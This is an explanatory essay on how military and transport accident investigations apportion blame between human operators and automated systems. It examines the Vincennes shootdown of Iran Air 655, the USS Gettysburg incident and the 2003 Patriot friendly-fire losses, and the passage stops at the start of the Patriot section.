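# How investigations of automated system failures divide blame between operators and machines

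## What accident reports decide, and what a moral crumple zone is

When a partly automated weapon, aircraft or car kills someone, a public body usually investigates and publishes a report on the cause. Regulators, prosecutors, manufacturers and newspapers then use the report to judge how much of the death was due to the operator, the machine, and the people who designed, bought or approved it, though the investigators may never have considered that question. "Operator" here means whoever supervises or works the automated system when it fails, such as a ship's watch officer, a missile crew, the safety driver of a test car or the owner of a car with driver assistance.

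Two military shootdowns show why it is hard to divide blame between operators and machines. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's Aegis system, a network of radars, computers and displays, had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, while a crewman kept reporting that it was descending. In March 2003 a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the soldiers fired in self-defence.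 A rule that operators should trust the machine might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado.

### Six kinds of inquiry

Several proceedings can follow a single death, and they do not answer the same question.

| Inquiry | Who runs it | Question it answers | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military command investigation | An officer whom the commander appoints | What happened, and did anyone in the command act wrongly? | Changes to training and equipment; censure or discipline |
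| UK board of inquiry | Officers of the armed service | What happened, and how can the service prevent a repeat? | Recommendations; a separate decision on discipline |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation | An independent US agency | What was the probable cause? | Safety recommendations, which are not binding |
| Defect investigation | The product's regulator | Does the product have a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous? | A recall |
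| Criminal trial | A public prosecutor, before a court | Did this defendant commit this crime? | Conviction and sentence, or acquittal |
| Civil trial | The injured person or the family, before a court | Does this defendant owe compensation? | Damages |

Military commands investigate their own accidents, as US Central Command did in the Vincennes case. Its head, General George Crist, ordered the inquiry on the day of the shootdown and gave it to Rear Admiral William Fogarty, an officer from his own headquarters. Fogarty held a week of hearings and signed his report on 28 July. The report then went to Crist, to Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and to Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, each of whom could approve or change its opinions. Crist issued a letter of censure to the ship's anti-air warfare officer. Crowe advised against it, and two weeks after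 Crist endorsed the report, Carlucci told him to withdraw the letter. The Vincennes report is therefore a set of documents by officials of rising rank who did not fully agree. All of them served the organisation that had bought Aegis and written the captain's rules of engagement.

Until 1997, Royal Air Force boards of inquiry had to consider whether aircrew who died in a crash had been negligent. In 1994 a Chinook helicopter flew into the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people aboard. The board thought the most probable cause was an unsuitable rate of climb, and it made no finding of negligence. But two senior officers who reviewed its work found both pilots "negligent to a gross degree", although the regulations allowed such a finding only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". Philip, Forsyth and colleagues (2011) judged in *The Mull of Kintyre Review* that the procedure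 was unfair to the dead, who had no representative and no appeal, whereas a living officer could cross-examine witnesses and, if disciplinary proceedings followed, have a court hear all the evidence afresh.

Partly because of that case, ministers in 1997 barred boards from attributing blame or negligence for deaths and serious injuries. The Tornado board of 2003 worked under this rule. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Military fatalities and the bereaved*, its job was to establish facts, recommend ways to prevent a recurrence and inform any later decision on discipline. In 2008 a new form of service inquiry replaced the boards.

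The NTSB conducts no-fault investigations, which aim to prevent accidents from recurring and may not decide guilt or liability. Section 831.4 in title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines them as fact-finding proceedings that have no adverse parties and are not conducted to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". A version of this disclaimer appears at the front of *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB's report on an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. But the same regulation has the agency determine "one or more probable causes", and in Tempe it chose "the failure of the vehicle operator" to monitor the road and the automated system, a finding that most readers will take as blame.

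The regulations also limit who can take part in an investigation. The investigator in charge may admit a manufacturer as a party, which lets it help examine the wreckage, because its engineers know the product. No party's representative may hold a legal position or act for claimants or insurers, so the victim's lawyer is excluded.

Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from introducing or using any part of a Board report in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. Litigants still try to use the reports. The plaintiffs in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, a 1991 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, wanted to rely on the report at trial, including for punitive damages, and General Electric and United Airlines moved to exclude it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied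 On It* describes a later case in which a federal court in Washington State struck the Board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

The bar in section 1154(b) applies to the Board's own report, which contains the probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual report (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). The section does not mention criminal trials, and it does not restrict what newspapers print.

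Defect investigations start with the product. Carmakers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of any safety defect that involves an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, and owners then receive a free repair or another remedy. The agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and a fuller engineering analysis within 18, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. The manufacturer can recall the product voluntarily or, as *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall* explains, on the agency's order. A driver's carelessness does not end a defect investigation, since a product can be dangerous because its users predictably grow careless.

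Courts have the narrowest view. A criminal court judges only those whom prosecutors have charged, who may not include the machine's designers. In a civil trial, the claimant chooses whom to sue and may well choose the manufacturer.

### Causes, contributing factors and the counterfactual test

Investigators rely on a counterfactual test to find causes. An act or design feature counts as a cause in the broad sense if the accident would not have happened had it been different. Investigators then rank these causes. The NTSB states its probable cause first, then lists contributing factors, which are conditions that helped bring about the accident but rank below the main cause. The British board that examined the Tornado used the terms "immediate cause" and "contributory factors" in much the same way.

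The trouble is that many conditions pass the test. The Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which an aircraft's transponder answers a radio challenge with a code, had failed without its crew's knowledge. A reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented the shootdown. If the soldiers had waited, the jet's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. If the battery's communications equipment had not still been in transit from the United States, the Patriot crew would have had a wider picture of the airspace and a better chance of recognising a friendly aircraft. A different return route might have kept the jet out of danger. The board also thought the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad for the threat Iraq posed. It said the immediate cause was that a Patriot missile had destroyed the aircraft, which was not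 in dispute. It listed eight contributory factors and did not rank them.

The counterfactual test cannot rank causes, so investigators must also judge which ones matter most. They could pick the last human act before the harm, the clearest departure from a rule, or the condition that someone could have changed most easily. These standards lead to different people. The first nearly always leads to the operator, because the operator acted closest in time to the harm, while the easiest change may have been open only to a programmer or a procurement office years earlier.

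Officials who summarised the Tornado's loss emphasised different facts. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister reporting to Parliament, focused on the Patriot battery, which had misidentified the jet and engaged it, though he added that no single cause was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command began with the failure of the British aircraft's transponder, which had led the Patriot system to misidentify it. The two versions are compatible, but each on its own would give a reader a different idea of whose equipment or soldiers had failed.

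Passing the counterfactual test does not establish fault, either. Scottish law treated the matters separately. Under a 1976 act, as a determination of the Scottish Courts sets out, a sheriff inquiring into a fatal accident had to state the cause of death, any reasonable precautions that might have avoided it, and any defects in the system of working that contributed to it. Admiral Crowe made a similar distinction in 1988 when he wrote that errors aboard the Vincennes did not necessarily mean culpability. He also used the counterfactual test in the crew's defence, reasoning that they would probably have acted no differently without the mistaken label of "F-14 fighter", so the mistake had not been critical.

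### Elish's argument

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named one way this ranking can go wrong. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by buckling in a crash. Elish presented an early version of the paper in 2015, before the first known deaths in cars under automated control.

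She argues first that automation spreads control among many people. In a modern Airbus, the pilot moves a stick, and a computer interprets the movement and moves the control surfaces within limits that engineers set long before the flight. Managers decide how pilots train, and regulators decide which designs are acceptable. But ideas about who is responsible have not changed. For decades, US aviation rules have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, and the courts have consistently upheld this.

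Meanwhile, the human's job has changed from performing the task to supervisory control, which means watching an automated system and stepping in when needed. People are bad at this, for reasons researchers have studied since the 1980s. One is automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Elish cites findings that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases and that their manual skills decline, and the NTSB called the Uber operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. Another is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The Patriot crew's decision looks like a case of automation bias, but the army had trained its crews to react quickly and to trust the system.

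Certification standards also shift blame to the pilot. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If it does so and the handover still goes badly, the autopilot has met its standard, and only the pilot can be found to have failed.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicators of the water level, and a misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission criticised the plant's management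 and the design of its controls, but it too wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, causing the aircraft to stall. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. French investigators listed system feedback and training as factors alongside the crew's responses. American news outlets led with the pilots, and one typical story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already begun to replace the faulty type of sensor.

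Elish acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. Whether those pilots had "little control" depends on whether control means being able to move the stick or understanding what the aircraft is doing. Her evidence is largely press coverage of a few accidents she selected, and she states that her subject is cultural blame, mainly in America, not legal liability. Official reports are a harder test of her idea because investigators have months to work, recorded data, and engineers to interpret it.

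Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. Blame went to the software and the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped it. Elish points out that the harm came to light slowly, after months of inquiry, and that the technicians had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong. She also notes that the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended, whereas at Three Mile Island and over the Atlantic the automation "performed as designed", the words Crowe used of Aegis.

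Three things must be true for an operator to be in a moral crumple zone. The operator must have had little control, which includes information, time and authority as well as access to a switch. The blame must be large in proportion to that control. It must also protect the system's reputation, so that the design escapes criticism it would otherwise have met. An inattentive driver who could easily have braked fails the first condition, and an officer whose superiors excuse him may fail the second. The third is the hardest to show, because blame is not a fixed quantity and investigators can criticise both an operator and a manufacturer in the same paragraph. But a motive for protecting the system can be visible. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* quotes a congressional aide who said, when the first leaks from the Vincennes inquiry pointed at the crew, that "the Navy has to protect the Aegis".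 Philosophers use the term responsibility gap for the opposite worry, that a machine's behaviour may leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible.

### Five questions for every report

1. **Who or what is the subject of the causal sentence?** It may be an operator who failed to watch, a battery that misidentified a jet, a transponder that broke or a company that took too little care.

2. **Which counterfactuals did the investigators try?** If they ask only what would have happened had the driver looked up, they will end with the driver. In Tempe the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or soften the impact. It also examined Uber's decision to switch off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

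3. **How do they describe the design?** "Performed as designed" is compatible with a poor design. Crowe, having written it, went on to recommend further work on the Aegis displays.

4. **Whom do the recommendations change?** The NTSB's probable cause in Tempe named the operator, yet its recommendations went to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state motor vehicle officials.

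5. **Who suffers consequences?** These range from a prison sentence or a recall to a letter of censure that a superior withdraws. The people who write the report seldom decide this, so the answer often lies in other records, sometimes years later.

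## The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

In the summer of 1988, American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq had been attacking merchant ships for four years. After an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the United States clarified in its rules of engagement that captains could fire before an attacker did. The cruiser USS Vincennes arrived in late May 1988. The Navy had sent it at short notice, so it missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed, and it had not yet been in combat. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield near the Strait of Hormuz that its air force shared with airlines.

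On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship chased them at high speed with the frigate Montgomery, and both ships opened fire at 06:43 Greenwich time. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, on a short trip across the Gulf to Dubai.

### Seven minutes

Admiral Fogarty's investigators built a single timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report from the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the Aegis system measured, and the crews' memories.

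The radar picked up the airliner at 06:47, at a distance of 47 nautical miles. Its transponder was sending 6760, the civilian code the control tower had assigned. As it crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable at his console. A schedule the ships had received five days earlier listed Flight 655 as leaving almost half an hour earlier than it did.

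At about 06:50 the supervisor saw a different code, 1100, in a mode that only military aircraft use. The ship's intelligence linked that code with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another crew member labelled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on one of the large screens. Around then, a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room where the captain was directing the battle.

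At 06:51 the crew of the Vincennes told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an F-14 was approaching and that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The admiral agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check what the aircraft was. In the same minute, an officer who had watched the aircraft climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial air) to Captain Will Rogers and his anti-air warfare officer. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

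When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. Then the tactical information coordinator, an operator who passed track data to the officers, began to report that the aircraft was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship. It was at 13,500 feet, still climbing and inside its assigned airway.

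| Time and distance | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47, 47 miles | Civilian code 6760 | Civilian code 6675; two men believed they heard someone report an F-14 |
| 06:50, 34 miles | Code 6760 only; 6,160 feet, climbing | Military code 1100; "possible F-14" |
| 06:52, 20 miles | About 10,000 feet, climbing | One operator thought it had begun to descend |
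| 06:53, 15 miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
| 06:54, 10 miles, missile launch | 12,950 feet, climbing, 385 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

Some entries in the right-hand column may date from after the launch. Fogarty traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to the altitude that Aegis recorded 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as the wreck fell towards the sea. Several others gave the same altitude for the moment of launch, and one testified that he could not get it out of his mind. Their testimony is therefore poor evidence of what they read on their consoles before Rogers fired. The spoken reports of a descent are better established. Fogarty accepted that Rogers heard them just before he enabled the firing key, and according to Admiral Crowe, the first came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

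The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Two of its crew thought it was a "Haj flight", the sailors' name for this regular service, and said they told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember being told. An observer described growing excitement and yelling in the Sides's command centre about a commercial aircraft. The captain judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He cited how far from his ship the aircraft would pass, the F-14's capability against ships, the absence of radar emissions, and what earlier flights had done.

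The captain of the Sides had an easier decision because his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. But only the first of his four reasons depended on his ship's position. Rogers could have weighed the other three, and he did give some weight to the missing emissions when he let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark. Rogers also had information that Iranian F-14s could carry missiles or bombs for use against ships and could fly with their radars off.

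### How an airliner got a fighter's code

Aegis automatically sent IFF challenges to the aircraft it was tracking, and Flight 655's transponder never answered with any code except 6760.

The identification supervisor also had a separate instrument, the remote control indicator, for challenging aircraft himself. When he selected a track's symbol on his console (the crew called this hooking it), the instrument set a read-gate at that aircraft's distance and displayed the replies from there. The symbol then moved with the aircraft, but the gate stayed where it was until he moved it by hand.

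Fogarty concluded from the data that the supervisor had hooked Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew on towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield. If a military aircraft on the ground there answered the challenge, the instrument would show its code as though Flight 655 had sent it. A transponder on the ground at that distance might normally have been out of reach, but that morning a duct had formed, a layer of air near the sea surface that traps radio waves and carries them unusually far.

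This explanation is a reconstruction, and nobody identified the aircraft that sent the code. Fogarty listed a C-130 transport, an F-4 and an F-14 as candidates, and General Crist called the explanation plausible. The evidence that the code did not come from Flight 655 is much stronger. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with that military mode, the ship's automatic challenges never detected it, and the crew of the Sides also read a civilian code. When the tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again after the F-14 report, he got only a civilian reply, but the label stayed on the screen.

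Altitude was also hard to follow on the ship's displays. The captain and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square, on which Aegis drew the tactical picture as symbols. The screens could show each track's course, speed and identity, along with a typed label of up to 24 characters, but not its altitude in real time. To find the altitude, someone had to select, or "hook", the track and read a number off a small display on his own console, where it was listed with range, speed, bearing and other data. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, he had to read the number, remember it, and read it again.

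Rogers had his screen and console focused on the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent danger, and he relied on his officers for information about aircraft. Fogarty thought it "entirely possible" that the coordinator had called out ranges that listeners took for altitudes, or that he had misread his display and swapped the two. The airliner's range was falling as it climbed, so either mistake could have made it seem to be descending.

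The display of the airway also misled the officers, though to a lesser degree. Flight 655 was well inside its 20-mile-wide corridor, about three and a half miles from the centre. The large screen showed the corridor as a single line, slightly out of place. Rogers believed that airliners kept close to the centre, so he took the offset as evidence that the aircraft was not an airliner.

### What Fogarty concluded

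Fogarty found that the Aegis system had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data for tactical information. Fogarty attributed the crew's errors largely to stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data. He found no negligent or culpable conduct by any American sailor or officer and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. He also held that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly low over a battle.

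The main psychological finding was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who has settled on an account of what is happening perceives new information in a way that fits it. The coordinator had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, was ignoring repeated warnings and was heading for the ship. He reported a dive, as might be expected of an attacker. He also thought the officer in the air-defence coordinator's seat was weak and inexperienced, and he began to act as the leader, breaking into the voice circuit at every opening and, according to witnesses, yelling by the end.

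That officer was inexperienced because Rogers had rearranged his air-defence team for service in the Gulf. He had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, as the anti-air warfare officer for the whole force, and a man who had not finished qualifying took over the coordinator's console. The change was meant to give Rogers better advice, but it also removed a check on the information reaching him. The officer beside him also had to act as a radio talker to the task force commander.

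Scenario fulfillment fits the facts, but the evidence for it is thin. Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the testimony conflicted with the tapes, but the two specialists arrived only after the formal hearing had closed. They inferred the coordinator's state of mind from his behaviour and from the lack of a better explanation. Their account does not rule out that he simply misread range as altitude, a mistake that stress would also make more likely.

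The tapes also could not establish what the officers making the decision had called up on their displays. They showed what many of the operators had selected on their consoles, but analysts could not extract the data for Rogers, his tactical action officer or the anti-air warfare officer. The analysts came from the Naval Surface Warfare Center and the Navy's systems command, and the head of the center's Aegis office led the team that went to Bahrain. The Sides's crew supported their finding that the airliner climbed throughout, but in assessing how well Aegis had performed, the analysts were close to judging their own work.

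Fogarty's recommendations are hard to reconcile with his praise. He asked the Navy to consider adding altitude to the large screens, which could not show it, and to look for a way to make the IFF gate follow a hooked track. Those two changes correspond to the crew's two most serious errors, reporting that the aircraft was descending and identifying it as an F-14. He also asked for an inquiry into why the ship's internal voice circuits had degraded under heavy use, and for a review of how the Navy trained Aegis operators in IFF. Elsewhere he observed that the Navy's tools for telling friend from foe were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that in confined waters altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

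The two positions are consistent only if "functioned as designed" means that the radar measured correctly and no part broke. Fogarty was right in that narrow sense. The gate stayed behind because engineers had built it to stay where the operator put it, and the screen did not show altitude because nobody had specified that it should.

The design only partly explains the error. A better screen would have made it easier to catch, but the crew could have caught it with the equipment on board. Crist wrote that a quick look at the display directly in front of the anti-air warfare officer would have shown the aircraft climbing. An officer had called out the correct answer. Rogers was also free to ask for a second reading, though he had less than a minute once the aircraft came within about ten miles.

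### Blame moves up the chain

Crist approved Fogarty's findings of fact and agreed that Rogers had made the correct decision on the information he had. But he was harder on the anti-air warfare officer, who had passed the reports of a descent to Rogers as fact without checking them, even though the voice delivering them "must have seemed increasingly hysterical". The officer had testified that he knew the men, had worked with them and had no reason to doubt them. Crist thought the officer's last report might have been pivotal, and issued him the letter of censure for failing to make sure the information was accurate.

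Crowe disagreed about how much any of this had mattered. He dismissed the F-14 label as uncritical because the aircraft's earlier label, "unidentified, assumed hostile", already obliged Rogers to treat it as a threat. Nor, he thought, would the correct altitude have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles out could still have dived on the ship. What counted, in his view, were six problems that Rogers could neither control nor discount:

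- the battle with the gunboats;
- the aircraft's departure from a military airfield;
- its course towards the ship;
- the absence of any telling electronic emissions;
- the unanswered warnings;
- the shortage of time.

This list omits both Aegis and the crew's reporting. It includes the lack of radar signals from the aircraft as one of the captain's difficulties, although the captain of the Sides took this as a sign that the aircraft was harmless.

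Crowe's argument shields the crew from blame. But if neither the label nor the reported dive changed the outcome, then any aircraft that left Bandar Abbas on that course and did not answer was likely to be shot down, and the cause lies in the rules of engagement and the decision to fight gunboats beneath an airway. Fogarty recommended leaving the rules unchanged. Crowe noted that the investigation had not focused on the policy of sending an Aegis cruiser into the strait, and he defended that policy, arguing that no other American ship could deal as well with Iran's Silkworm missiles.

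Crowe placed the main responsibility with Iran. He wrote that its actions were "the proximate cause of this accident" because it had begun the surface fight and then let an airliner fly into it. Fogarty had said only that Iran must share the responsibility. Fogarty's timeline partly supports Crowe's charge, because Iranian boats had been harassing merchant ships since early morning and the tower did not warn the flight. But the American ships opened fire only four minutes before take-off, and Crowe thought the pilots had probably not known of the battle.

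Crowe held the dead pilots to a stricter standard than the Vincennes crew. He called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the challenges "significantly negligent". Fogarty had attributed this failure to the pilots' workload during take-off and climb, when they had to talk to two control centres. He also found the warnings ambiguous because a pilot could not tell which aircraft the ship was addressing. Most of the warnings gave a course, a speed and a position. The last one came from the Sides, less than a minute before Rogers fired, and according to the timeline it gave the transponder code, which a pilot could have checked against his own. Fogarty proposed that future warnings include the code. Crist rejected the proposal and called the existing wording adequate.

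Crowe opposed the censure. He wrote that the officer's performance did not amount to culpability, and that a non-punitive letter was supposed to be private and not affect a career, which the publicity around the case had made impossible. On 19 August Carlucci approved the findings and agreed with Crowe about the letter.

Officially, then, no American was at fault and the machine had worked. The case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only partly. Attributing the error to the crew's psychology protected the reputation of Aegis, but senior officers shielded the crew from the consequences and shifted the blame to Iran.

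### Challenges to the official account

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, held its own inquiry. Its November 1988 report concluded that the airliner's crew either had not been monitoring the distress frequency or had not recognised that the challenges were meant for them. The second possibility weakens Crowe's charge of negligence, because a pilot who knows that his transponder is identifying him has little reason to think that a warning to an unidentified aircraft is meant for him.

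Psychologists who testified to a panel of the House Armed Services Committee in October 1988 accepted that expectation and stress had shaped what the crew perceived. But they argued that this error, known as scenario fulfillment, reflected a design problem as much as it excused any individual. Research had already shown that people under pressure tend to see what they expect to see, so the Navy could have anticipated this kind of error in its training and displays.

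Rogers disputed the stress explanation and found some support inside the military. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, used regression, correlation and graphs to compare the altitudes, speeds and ranges that witnesses remembered with those on the tapes. Dotterway also interviewed Rogers. Her results supported his argument that there had been a problem with track numbers and that a second aircraft was involved. She concluded that stress had mattered less than the failure to tell two aircraft apart, which she attributed mainly to a lack of feedback that would have corrected the error.

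Fogarty's timeline contains some evidence of such a problem. Aegis first reported the airliner to the other ships as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, but by then the number belonged to something 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots that the crew later reported for Flight 655, which was actually doing about 360. However, the altitude does not match the reported 7,800 feet, and Fogarty had ruled out a related fault, in which two tracks share one number on the data link. The thesis also relied partly on the testimony of the man with most to gain from its conclusion. The possibility still matters for dividing blame, because an operator who typed in a reassigned number and read another aircraft's data would have accurately reported what the system showed him.

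The most damaging challenge came in July 1992, when Newsweek and the ABC News programme Nightline reported that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired. Crowe conceded the point on Nightline but denied a cover-up. The crew had told the aircraft in their warnings that the ship was in international waters. The ship's position bears on Crowe's reasoning about the proximate cause, which depended on Iran having forced the battle on the Americans. It has no bearing on whether the crew misread a display.

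The Navy treated the deployment as honourable service and awarded the crew combat action ribbons. In 1990 it gave Rogers the Legion of Merit for his time in command, and the ship's air-warfare coordinator received a commendation medal. The citations did not mention the airliner. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, without admitting legal liability. No court ever ruled on how much the crew, the commanders or the designers of Aegis had contributed to the shootdown.

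### The Gettysburg, 2024

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser fired the same family of missile at aircraft it had misidentified. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. It mistook two American F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles. One of its missiles shot down a Super Hornet after the two crew had ejected. The other passed a plane-length or two behind the second aircraft, and nobody died in the incident.

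The Navy released its investigation of the USS Gettysburg shootdown in December 2025 with heavy redactions. In this case, the combat system had not been working properly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently in several ways, as had Link 16, the data network over which friendly aircraft report their positions. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems too. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the combat information centre had just changed, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction.

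Human errors accompanied these faults. Planners had not sent the night's air-defence plan to every unit, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a ceasefire but did not do so for almost five minutes. Investigators also referred to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The watch in 2024 trusted equipment that had stopped giving them the full picture, a form of automation bias not seen on the Vincennes, where officers in 1988 believed their shipmates over correct data on their consoles.

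The investigators blamed the captain most. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes them calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They said that action at several levels could have prevented it, and found that sailors across the carrier's group had enough information and time to stop the shootdown. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

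The Navy excused the captain of the Vincennes although his ship's system had supplied correct data, but it condemned the captain of the Gettysburg although his ship's system was faulty. Much of the difference comes from the standard that each investigation applied. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on the information that had reached him. The War Zone reports that the Gettysburg investigators measured the captain's decision against the "totality of information available". They counted the ship's deficient equipment against him because he had been able to understand and mitigate it, so their standard made the operator responsible for managing a known defect in the machine. Yet they also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation.

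Official accounts gave the public different impressions of how much the combat system was to blame. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (sailors challenging a decision they think is wrong) and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis. But on the day of the release, officers told reporters that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet and came partly from software, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

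Before the findings came out, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, warned in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the Navy would find it easier to blame one commanding officer than to answer questions about its systems. He alleged that the ship's command-and-decision software had arrived with faults that delayed IFF, electronic-warfare and position messages, and that nobody had told the crew. The officers' later remarks support his claim that the software had faults, but not his claim that the Navy had concealed them from the ship. Eyer did not absolve the crew. He said one operator had received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, and another had identified the jet by its radar but reported this only by pressing a button, so the message got stuck in the computer.

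Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame. When he signed off on the investigation, he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that the group had accumulated from its worn equipment and limited proficiency. The 1988 endorsements contain no such admission. The consequences for everyone else are largely unknown. The Gettysburg's captain left his post in January 2025; Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while Eyer wrote that it had not fired him. The published investigation omits names and penalties, and a senior official told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

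## The Patriot friendly-fire deaths, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews believed equipment that was wrong, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who had believed one another over a correct radar picture.

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that entered service in the early 1980s. The Army first meant it for use against aircraft, but in Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. But its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like Patriot's.

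### How Patriot classifies a track

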